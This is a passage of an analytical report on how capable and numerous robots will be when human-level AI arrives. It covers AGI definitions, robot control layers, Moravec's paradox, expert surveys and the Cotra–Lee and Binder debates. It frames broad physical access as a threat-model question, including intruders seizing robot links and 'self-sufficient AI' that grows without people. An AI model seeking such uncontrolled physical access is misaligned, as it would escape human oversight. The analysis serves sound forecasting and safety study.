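# How mature robots will be when human-level AI arrives, and whether AI would gain broad physical access through them

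## What the question asks, and how a robot is controlled

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what people can do, but definitions differ on whether that includes manual work. How mature robots will be when such AI arrives depends in large part on the definition. If an AI system has to fix sinks and stock shelves to count as human-level, then capable robots must already exist when it arrives. If it only has to match people at work that can be done from a computer, the definition implies nothing about robots, which might be common and skilful by then or rare and clumsy.

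Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual technical name for AI of this kind, fall on both sides. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to do at least as well as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental skills. It divides cognition into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator turns a signal into motion or force, as the motor in a joint does.) The psychological theory behind the list does cover the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten parts with a standard catalogue of sixteen broad human abilities and counts six omissions, including touch, the sense of one's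 own movement and psychomotor skill. The closest the Hendrycks tests come to measuring hand skills is a task on moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to lift a cup.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) includes "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators" in its list of abilities, next to operating a computer and using tools. But it leaves open how to combine the scores within each group of abilities. Under the simplest method it mentions, pooling the results of all the tasks in a group, good writing and speech could make up for poor motor control.

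The question of how mature robots will be remains open if "human-level AI" means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. Expert surveys have also used broader definitions, some of which include physical work. Even a definition that includes manual work would guarantee only that some robot can do plumbing, not that a hundred million such robots exist or that anyone has put the AI in charge of them.

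### Three conditions for broad physical access

Physical access is the ability of a software system to move things in the world by commanding machines, without a person carrying out each act. This definition excludes cases where an AI relies on people to do the physical work, as when Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in its office with human labour. A later experiment used a robot dog in place of people. AI may get a lot done through people, but it needs their willingness at every step, and progress in robotics hardly changes that.

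Physical access would be broad only if three conditions held at the same time. The software must be able to control a robot well enough to finish real tasks. There must be enough robots of useful kinds. And the software must have a connection through which it can send them commands, whether an owner grants it access or an intruder takes it.

One condition can be met while another is not. *How fast could robot production scale up*, from Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids (robots of roughly human shape) in 2025, compared with about 570,000 robotic arms, so even an excellent humanoid controller would have had few robots to run. An outside AI would get no physical access from a factory full of arms on a closed network.

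Connection is the condition that could change most abruptly. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, notes that robot intelligence currently runs mostly on the robot itself, in a model customised to that type of machine, so adding AI to a robot takes a deliberate decision and laborious engineering. A general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, is built for text, code and computer work. It runs in a data centre, and its makers have not tuned it to any particular type of robot. If such a model could control robots well, a software update giving it access to their sensors and motors would be enough to add abilities to machines already in use, without new parts. Isola presumes that users would have to give permission, and adds that hackers could exploit the same link. This is only a possible future, but if Isola is right, the number of robots AI can control could jump within a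 year even if factories built no more than usual.

The count also depends on how one defines a robot. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects, which includes self-driving cars and drones. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the main international robotics association's definition for its statistics, which excludes both. The narrow definition suits a study of factory equipment, but the broad one fits the question of physical access better, since software that controls a car can move a tonne of steel.

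### From an instruction to a joint movement

VerWey divides a robot's hardware into five systems: structure, actuators, power, computing and sensors. A typical industrial arm has six or seven precision motors, runs on wall power and has few sensors beyond the encoders that measure each joint's angle. A humanoid needs 20 to 30 or more motors, a battery of perhaps 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, cameras, force sensors at important joints, balance sensors and a much more powerful computer. The arm costs roughly $20,000 to $150,000 and the humanoid $50,000 to $500,000. None of this hardware requires AI. The Stanford review includes early robotic vacuum cleaners and surgical robots that a person controls from a distance (teleoperation) among its examples of robots without AI.

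The task "put the plate on the stove" illustrates what happens between an order and a movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) used this task with a simulated seven-joint arm on a fixed base in a kitchen.

The instruction first has to become a physical goal. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, works through a similar case, the storing of a sealed container in a cabinet, and its scheme carries over to the plate. The desired end state might be

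$$\text{On}(\text{plate}, \text{stove}) \wedge \text{Supported}(\text{plate}) \wedge \text{Released}(\text{plate}) \wedge \text{Upright}(\text{plate})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". "Supported" and "Released" look fussy, but without them an arm that held the plate against the burner forever would pass. Keeping the plate level on the way is a constraint, and a short route is only a preference. The system also has to tie the words to the scene: which of two plates, and whether a pan already sits on the burner. When the camera view does not decide the matter, it should look again or ask.

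Planning comes next. Berman and colleagues break the task into stages: identify the right object, bring the arm to it, line up the gripper, grasp firmly, carry, and set down. An error at any stage can ruin the attempt, though the arm can usually recover. A planner may express the stages in words or in more geometric terms. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the plan is a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration.

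A policy then turns the plan into motion. It is a program, usually a trained neural network, that converts what a robot senses into its next movement. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers generally start with a network already trained on images and text and train it further to output robot movements, as *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes. Some VLAs also do the planning, going straight from the instruction to movements.

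In *StairVLA* (2026), the policy receives the instruction, two camera views and eight numbers that describe the robot's state. It outputs seven numbers: three for how far to shift the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for the gripper. A safety limit caps each step at 5 centimetres of movement and 0.20 radians (about 11 degrees) of rotation, so carrying a plate 60 centimetres would take at least twelve commands. The robot carries out 8 commands a second in one of the test tasks and 20 in the other.

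None of the seven numbers refers to a joint. A calculation called inverse kinematics works back from the wanted position of the hand to an angle for each joint, and the lowest and fastest layer of control has to make the motors reach those angles. The most common method at this level is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets the push on a joint by the rule

$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_D\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

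Here $e$ is the gap between the target angle and the measured one, $u$ is the command to the motor, and the three $K$s are strengths that engineers choose. The first term acts like a spring, pulling harder as the gap grows. The second adds up past error, which supplies the steady push that holds the arm and plate up against gravity. The third acts like a damper and slows fast swings. In practice engineers nest several such loops, with the position loop outside the velocity loop and a still faster motor-current loop inside both. A large first $K$ makes the spring stiff, which places the plate precisely but also pushes it with dangerous force if it catches on the edge of a pan.

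The layers of control run at different speeds. Unlike an arm on a fixed base, a legged robot cannot wait for its next instruction without falling over. Berman and colleagues put real-time control of their legged robots' joints at about 83 commands a second. Many designs therefore pair a slower network that plans with a faster one that acts. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the planning network runs about 10 times a second and the acting network about 20. This means the acting network works from guidance that is already slightly out of date. If the plate has started to slip in the meantime, a rough estimate of its current position is more useful than a perfect description of its earlier one.

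Information also travels upwards. The Shanghai team describes the control system as a hierarchy of closed loops, in which lower layers report progress and problems and can reject a command that would threaten balance, cause a collision or overheat a motor. How much harm an AI's mistakes do therefore depends partly on which layer it controls. Lower layers can check a bad plan before the robot moves, but few of these checks remain when a neural network sets the motor forces directly.

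The way an AI is connected to a robot also affects how much the AI has to be good at. Berman and colleagues connected language models to robots in four ways: the model set motor forces or hand movements itself, wrote a controller program, trained a new policy by trial and error, or gave instructions to a policy that someone else had already trained. All four count as AI controlling a robot. A model using a ready-made policy mainly needs judgement about what to do next, while a model that controls the motors directly has to handle everything, including balance if the robot has legs. A claim that a model can or cannot control a robot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these connections the model had.

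The claim should also cover transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. A policy that has set a thousand white plates on one stove may fail with a glass plate in another kitchen. VerWey judged in February 2026 that robots still did best at the separate tasks they were designed and trained for, and "fail when forced to adapt". Transfer matters more for broad physical access than skill at a familiar task does, because most of the world is outside any training set.

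### Moravec's paradox

People expected robots to lag behind AI before any of these systems existed. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991), then director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, described the disappointing early record of robotics. By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs "took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table", and often failed completely. Moravec rated the robot programs well below a six-month-old child. Carnegie Mellon had since built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, provided that somebody typed in the moves. The only robots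 available to find and move the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

He concluded that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting, and gave an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it. People overlook how hard it is to pick up a chess piece because everyone can do it. Others later named the observation Moravec's paradox.

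Moravec estimated that the average computer of his day was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He extrapolated from the circuitry of the retina that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second, and he predicted when faster computers would reach each stage in closing the gap. Computers have since reached that speed. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses a higher figure for the brain, between a hundred trillion and ten thousand trillion operations a second, and still finds it similar to a single H100, a widely used AI chip. A shortage of computing power can hardly be the main thing holding robots back now, although fitting enough of it inside a battery-powered body is a separate problem.

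Erdil also finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill is hard to replicate in machines when it is old and being better at it also greatly improved survival or reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. He also notes that the genome is much too small to store the brain's connections. In his account, people inherit a design and a very good way of learning, then acquire the skills within their lifetime. Engineers without such a good learning method can compensate by using far more data than any person sees.

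Robots mostly lack that kind of data, which language models had. The Stanford review compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a language model with at most a million or so episodes in the largest robot datasets, where an episode is the full record of one task. Tokens and episodes are not directly comparable, but people had already written the text for other reasons, while much of the best humanoid data exists only because somebody teleoperated a robot through the motions. Simulation is cheaper but often fails to reproduce the messiness of real environments.

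Erdil therefore expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, though he called this picture speculative. VerWey adds that hardware is also a constraint, because batteries, motors, sensors and actuators improve far more slowly than software, and even a perfect control policy needs a hand to carry it out.

Moravec's paradox applies more strongly to the lower layers of control. Working out that the gripper must open before it closes on the plate is close to what language models already do. Feeling the plate slip and correcting mid-movement is the old animal skill. An AI that matched people at remote work would presumably be good at the higher layers, but its test scores would be little evidence of its ability at the lower ones. The paradox also doesn't indicate how long the lag would last, which could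 be one year or thirty. An AI able to do remote work would provide a very large supply of new engineers, and might also try controlling the robots itself. Moravec's observation is only a weak guide to the effect of either, because it describes what human engineers found hard to build.

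## Surveys and forecasts: when experts expected robots to match people

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040.

The dates rested on an updated version of his 1991 estimate from the retina. The image-processing layer of the human retina covers about a million small regions and makes about ten detections of an edge or a movement in each of them every second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that one such detection takes at least 100 computer instructions. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, which gives

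$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 75{,}000 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

or ten times the earlier figure. A typical personal computer fell short by a factor of at least a million, and he thought the industry would need another 30 or 40 years to close the gap. He did not see bodies as the obstacle, since industrial arms were already adequate for manual work.

Computers became as powerful as Moravec predicted, but the robots he expected by 2010 did not appear. Households could buy robot vacuum cleaners by then, but not a person-sized machine that handled a range of chores. Moravec had also written that it would count against his theory if robots still lacked particular skills after computers had matched the whole brain. That fairly describes robotics today, since the computing power of a single AI chip now falls within the usual estimates for the brain. He thought such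 a failure would point to some unknown ability of brains, though the shortage of training data is a more ordinary explanation.

His explanation for why earlier robots failed commercially, that they were too unreliable, has proved more accurate. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use in 1999. Customers wanted at least six months without a serious problem, and they returned machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

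### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Most later forecasts pool the guesses of many people. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran similar surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported 352 responses to the first survey, a rate of 21%. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The 2023 survey, the largest, widened the pool from two venues to six and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

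The organisers asked about human-level machines in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Read literally, both definitions cover physical work. In both cases, the organisers told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

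| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates come from averaged curves. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to them, the chance that person $i$ gave to the milestone arriving by year $t$. The group forecast is the average

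$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the "50% date" is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches one half. It need not be a date that a typical respondent would have named. If 40% of respondents gave the milestone almost no chance this century, the other 60% would have to be more than 80% confident before the average reached one half.

The 2023 dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, which is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap could reflect an expectation that robots will lag behind AI, with desk work automated by 2047 and plumbing by 2116. Grace and colleagues list a similar explanation, that respondents may have pictured physical manipulation when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, but they say they don't know the real reason.

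Several survey answers count against this reading. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median number of years until an even chance of automating particular jobs, among respondents who had to name a date. The medians were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers, while other respondents gave 40 years for automating all tasks. AI research is among the least physical jobs, so a lag in robotics can't explain why its date was later than the one for all tasks, or 20 years later than the one for surgery.

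In 2023 respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They named computer and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sports with 39. Most surgeons and some scientists need skilled hands, but construction and repair were not in the top five. The organisers also asked directly about one manual job, installing the electrical wiring in a new home from a one-sentence instruction. The forecast was 17 years, or about 2040, five years sooner than for routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

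Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the organisers put the question. The people who gave dates for full automation had just considered four specific jobs and then thought of one that would be very hard to automate, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Physical work may account for part of the gap, but we can't tell from these data how many years it adds.

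### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

Narrower forecasts are easier to check. The 2016 respondents gave dates for 32 specific tasks, three of which need a robot body. They gave a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years (early 2022). They gave the same chance that non-specialised robot hardware could assemble any LEGO set from its instructions within 8.4 years (late 2024), and that a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets within 11.8 years (2028). Only about 30 people answered each of these questions.

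Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened. The respondents' probabilities implied roughly 9, so the forecasts were good overall. None of the three robot tasks was among the 10, but only laundry was overdue, because the even-odds dates for LEGO and the race were still ahead. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

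Levermore's method was somewhat hard on the forecasters. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, do it within a year, whereas Levermore looked for public achievements. No lab had much commercial reason to build a robot that could assemble every LEGO set ever sold. Lack of commercial incentive is a weaker excuse for laundry, which is useful work.

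*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found more optimism about LEGO than in 2016. In 2023 the forecasts put all three tasks within ten years, by 2033. The expected date for laundry had therefore slipped from 2022 to somewhere between 2023 and 2033. The exact wording matters when judging newer demonstrations against these forecasts. A robot doesn't meet the standard if it folds neatly but at half the speed of a shop assistant, or if it assembles only a single LEGO model it has practised.

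### Did robotics experts expect a longer wait?

People who build robots might be expected to know best how hard the physical part is. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, tested this in early 2017 by asking three groups when a computer might be able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the respondents were 200 researchers who had published at AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article about AI on the website The Conversation.

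| Chance of arrival | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The robotics experts' 50% date is only four years later than the AI experts', and that difference may not be meaningful. Respondents picked from a short list of options that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh interpolated between them, so respondents could not have expressed a difference as small as four years. At the 10% level, the robotics experts were more optimistic than the AI experts.

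Walsh also asked all respondents which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. On average, the robotics experts chose 29.0, the AI experts 31.1 and the readers 36.5. The difference between the two expert groups could easily be due to chance. Some of the largest disagreements between experts and readers concerned office professions such as economist, which 39% of readers and 12% of experts thought was at risk.

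Walsh's paper, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), lists well-known respondents, including Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and prominent sceptic about robot hands. If such specialists knew better than others that robot bodies would delay progress, we would expect a bigger difference in the forecasts. But the question referred to "a computer" and to "most" professions, so a robotics expert could have answered it without considering physical jobs such as plumbing.

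### Forecasts from 2026

The newest large survey avoids the problem by excluding physical work from its definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to AI that can do all the work a person can do remotely.

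The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The "if" is easy to drop when quoting these dates. Multiplying the two figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and interpolating between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065 puts an even chance at around 2057. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's beliefs, so it is rough.)

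By this reckoning, a panel in 2026 gave a later date for office work alone than AI researchers in 2023 gave for all tasks, including physical ones. Both forecasts can't be right. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so subtracting one survey's date from another's doesn't show how long robots will lag. The panel may also have underestimated AI's progress on software. Its median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

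Metaculus, a website where users publish and update forecasts, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI in April 2026. In mid-2026, users expected about 4.5 robotics companies to reach a valuation above $100 billion before 2032. Another question lists several criteria for wide use of robots in US homes, and users expected about 3.8 of them to be met before 2033.

In July 2026 Metaculus users also gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost $20,000 or less by 2030. One reason they listed was that many robots, including humanoids, already sell for less than that. The main uncertainty is whether a cheap robot will learn new tasks well enough to qualify. On another Metaculus question, about the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers in the US, forecasters listed a reason to expect more of these jobs to remain in 2030, which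 was that humanoid and four-legged robots are not ready for mass deployment.

All of this suggests considerable optimism about the robot industry, but none of these questions gives a date when robots will match people at physical work. A company can be worth $100 billion, for example, because investors expect capable robots later.

### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argue about a much more demanding milestone and give their reasons, which surveys mostly don't collect. Cotra works at METR, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems that, together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, could keep growing their own population without human mental or physical labour. The machines would keep running,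 repair themselves and expand even if a plague killed everyone.

Cotra thinks robots will more likely than not match people within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree less about AI's cognitive abilities than these numbers suggest. Lee had written earlier that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, but that it would not have enough robot bodies to operate. He is describing a world in which something like human-level AI exists but robots are far from ready.

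Lee's main example is Starship, a company that delivers lunches with sidewalk robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where they were operating, thought they worked very well, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. No major hardware breakthrough was missing. Lee can't say exactly what slowed them, but he suspects a combination of engineering for reliability, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin margins. If a box on wheels takes this long to spread, a humanoid should take longer.

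Lee sees two gaps in current humanoids. One is the hand, which has to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. The other, which he calls "really huge", is energy efficiency, reliability and the cost of repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades. Even after someone built a prototype with every human ability, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

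Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger bottleneck than their bodies, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Manufacturers already build thousands of humanoids, but people get little use out of them because the software is poor. If the software improved, the bodies would already be available, and manufacturers would be building more each year. She asks Lee whether, if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production doubled annually, one should simply extrapolate that growth.

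Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but says the extrapolation leaves out repair. If production doubled every year from Epoch AI's estimate of 16,000 humanoids in 2025, about 33 million would be working by the end of 2035, assuming none wore out. Lee's example of a bad robot is one whose elbow motor fails after a week. If every robot failed that quickly and nobody repaired it, only about 315,000 would be working at any moment in 2035, despite 16 million being built that year. Durability can matter as much as output, and sales figures don't measure it.

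The two also disagree about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to keep using cheaper, sturdier, specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and to pay people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. Those people have to be on site, whether in a crawl space or at a mine in Chile, so companies would need far more than a few thousand of them. Companies also depend on the knowledge in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will find it profitable to train AI on this sort of work, and that more capable systems would handle an unfamiliar task by reading about it, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

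Lee's view seems better supported on timing, because sidewalk robots and driverless taxis both took years to spread after the machines worked. But human engineers and managers set the pace in both cases. Cotra's forecast assumes much more capable AI, which might shorten those years of debugging, and the past has no example of that. Her forecast also allows for superintelligent systems that skip humanoids and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, so someone who shares her confidence need not expect tens of millions of humanoids by 2036.

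Cotra and Lee agree fairly well on what to watch. Cotra would like graphs of humanoid production and of how fast robotic hands improve, and she would lengthen her timeline for robots if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would watch how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. He says that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would show he was wrong even if their hands were bad, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

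Both also take seriously the possibility of a stage in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he doubts people would put up with it. AI would then have a lot of influence over physical work but little physical access of its own.

### What the surveys can show

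These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 half of the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the people who named years put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and weighted them equally to get the date of 2047.

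Changes over time are more informative, as long as the wording stays fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The survey team checked whether the wider pool of venues explained the shift, and it didn't seem to. This is decent evidence that AI researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about robots, because the respondents mostly work on software and few of the questions concerned physical tasks.

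The surveys also cover only part of what physical access requires. A task counts as feasible once a single well-funded lab could manage it within a year, which might mean one robot in one building. The broader milestones also require the machine to be cheaper than a worker, but respondents were told to ignore adoption. Their dates are therefore weak evidence about how many robots will exist, and they aren't evidence about who or what can send those robots commands.

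The most important questions here are how many years after AI can do essentially all remote work robots will be able to do most physical work, and how many robots will exist when AI can first do that remote work. None of these surveys asked either question. The closest item was about what follows high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. But that milestone includes physical tasks, so the answers only cover the period after robots can already do the work.

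## Theoretical arguments: would a human-level AI be able to run robots?

With no survey evidence on how long robots would lag behind AI that can do all remote work, the debate rests mostly on argument. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the case for expecting a short one. Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has in mind AI of this kind that works at a competitive cost. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

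- Remote jobs, taken together, demand real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. Binder's examples are mechanical engineering and animation.
- People already run machines from a distance. They perform surgery, build structures under the sea and handle radioactive material this way.
- A person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar machine is passable within a few hours and proficient within months. An AI with the same mental skills should manage something similar.
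- So an AI that can do every remote job could learn to run robots, and companies would have every incentive to teach it.

If human-level AI means AI that can do all remote work, and operating a robot from a distance counts as remote work, then human-level AI can run robots by definition. This shifts the uncertainty to when human-level AI will arrive. If robot control is the last remote skill AI acquires, human-level AI will arrive later, and for some years before that there could be systems that do 95% of remote work but can't control a gripper.

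Binder accepts that an AI could in principle handle programming and paperwork but not machines. He doubts that development will go that way, because the skills overlap so much. His argument depends on the size of that overlap, not on the definition.

### Do the skills carry over?

Remote work and robot control seem to overlap heavily in spatial reasoning and physical prediction. An AI that designs gearboxes as well as an engineer does must know a lot about how solid things fit, slide and break. The overlap in real-time control is more doubtful, because most remote work involves text, drawings and web pages, which don't change while the worker thinks. Drone pilots and remote crane drivers do need quick reactions, but they are a small part of the remote workforce. An AI could probably do nearly all remote work, measured by wages, without having to react within a tenth of a second.

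One experiment gives a reason to doubt that general knowledge turns into physical skill by itself. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence further trained its general robot policy on household tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, usually with less than nine hours of new data per task. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The company gave the same further training to a standard image-and-text model that had not been trained on large amounts of robot data. That model succeeded at none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. But it was far from human-level AI, and general-purpose language models have since begun to outrank purpose-built robot models on some benchmarks.

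Robot builders disagree about how much general knowledge helps. According to the newsletter Robotic Learning, Physical Intelligence starts from one of Google's vision-language models, while a rival company, Generalist, builds its models from scratch. Generalist thinks that once there is enough good robot data, preconceptions from earlier training do more harm than good. If Generalist is right, much of what an AI learns from text and pictures may be of little use for the low-level control that moves a robot's fingers. The AI could still run the robot through a specialised policy, but somebody would have to build that policy.

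Binder's argument is hardest to defend where it moves from slow planning to fast physical contact. A model that needs a second to choose each action can decide where a plate should go, but it can't catch one that falls from a kitchen counter, because the plate hits the floor in under half a second. Binder agrees that large models are too slow to run the fast control loop, and that running it well takes detailed knowledge of how the actuator behaves, but he doesn't think either is a hard limit. Future models may run many times faster than human thought, and companies already pair a slower reasoning network with a faster acting one. He adds that most hand skill consists of very short interactions, such as a grasp or a small adjustment, which robots could practise in enormous numbers.

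Engineers also have an older way to split the work. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) explains it with a robot arm that writes on a whiteboard without smashing the tip of the marker. For more than 40 years, roboticists have known how to make an arm behave as if it had an imaginary spring and shock absorber attached. In each direction the arm pushes with a force

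$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x) - D\,v$$

where $x$ is the position of the marker, $v$ is its speed, $K$ is the stiffness of the spring and $D$ is the strength of the damping. The engineer makes the spring soft in the direction that points into the board and stiff along its surface. Suppose the target lies 2 centimetres behind the surface. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the marker presses with 2 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. With 5,000 newtons per metre it presses with 100 newtons, and the tip is ruined.

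A slow AI could choose $K$, $D$ and the target, then leave the pushing to a simple controller that runs hundreds of times a second, so fast contact doesn't always require a fast AI. The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that force control hasn't been that widespread in modern machine learning, which suggests that robots are clumsy partly because researchers have neglected a known method. But a whiteboard is flat and doesn't move. When a robot peels an orange or pushes a plug into a socket it can't see, the direction in which it should be soft keeps changing, and it has to sense that change.

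Skilled workers also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't easily put into words. Binder replies that office work is full of it too, so an AI that matches remote workers must already be good at picking it up, and that what one copy learns can pass to every other copy. This is a fair point about the ability to learn, but physical work leaves less material to learn from. Office workers leave emails, drafts and code behind them. As Physical Intelligence points out, nobody posts instructions online for how to move your arm when you clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can really explain it. A human-level AI might learn such things quickly once it had a robot to practise with, but it would not start out knowing them.

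### How much of the work needs hands

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder also tries to measure how much physical skill an automated economy would need. He takes the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaces all workers with robots and computer chips. He then calculates which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Restaurants, schools and law firms nearly disappear, because robots don't need them to build more robots.

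He then lists the occupations in this mix of industries and looks them up in O\*NET, a US database that breaks each occupation into detailed work activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and groups the activities by what it would take to automate them.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| No longer needed, or possible to do remotely | about 53% | Software |
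| Operating a machine, such as a crane or a truck | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI that sends the control signals |
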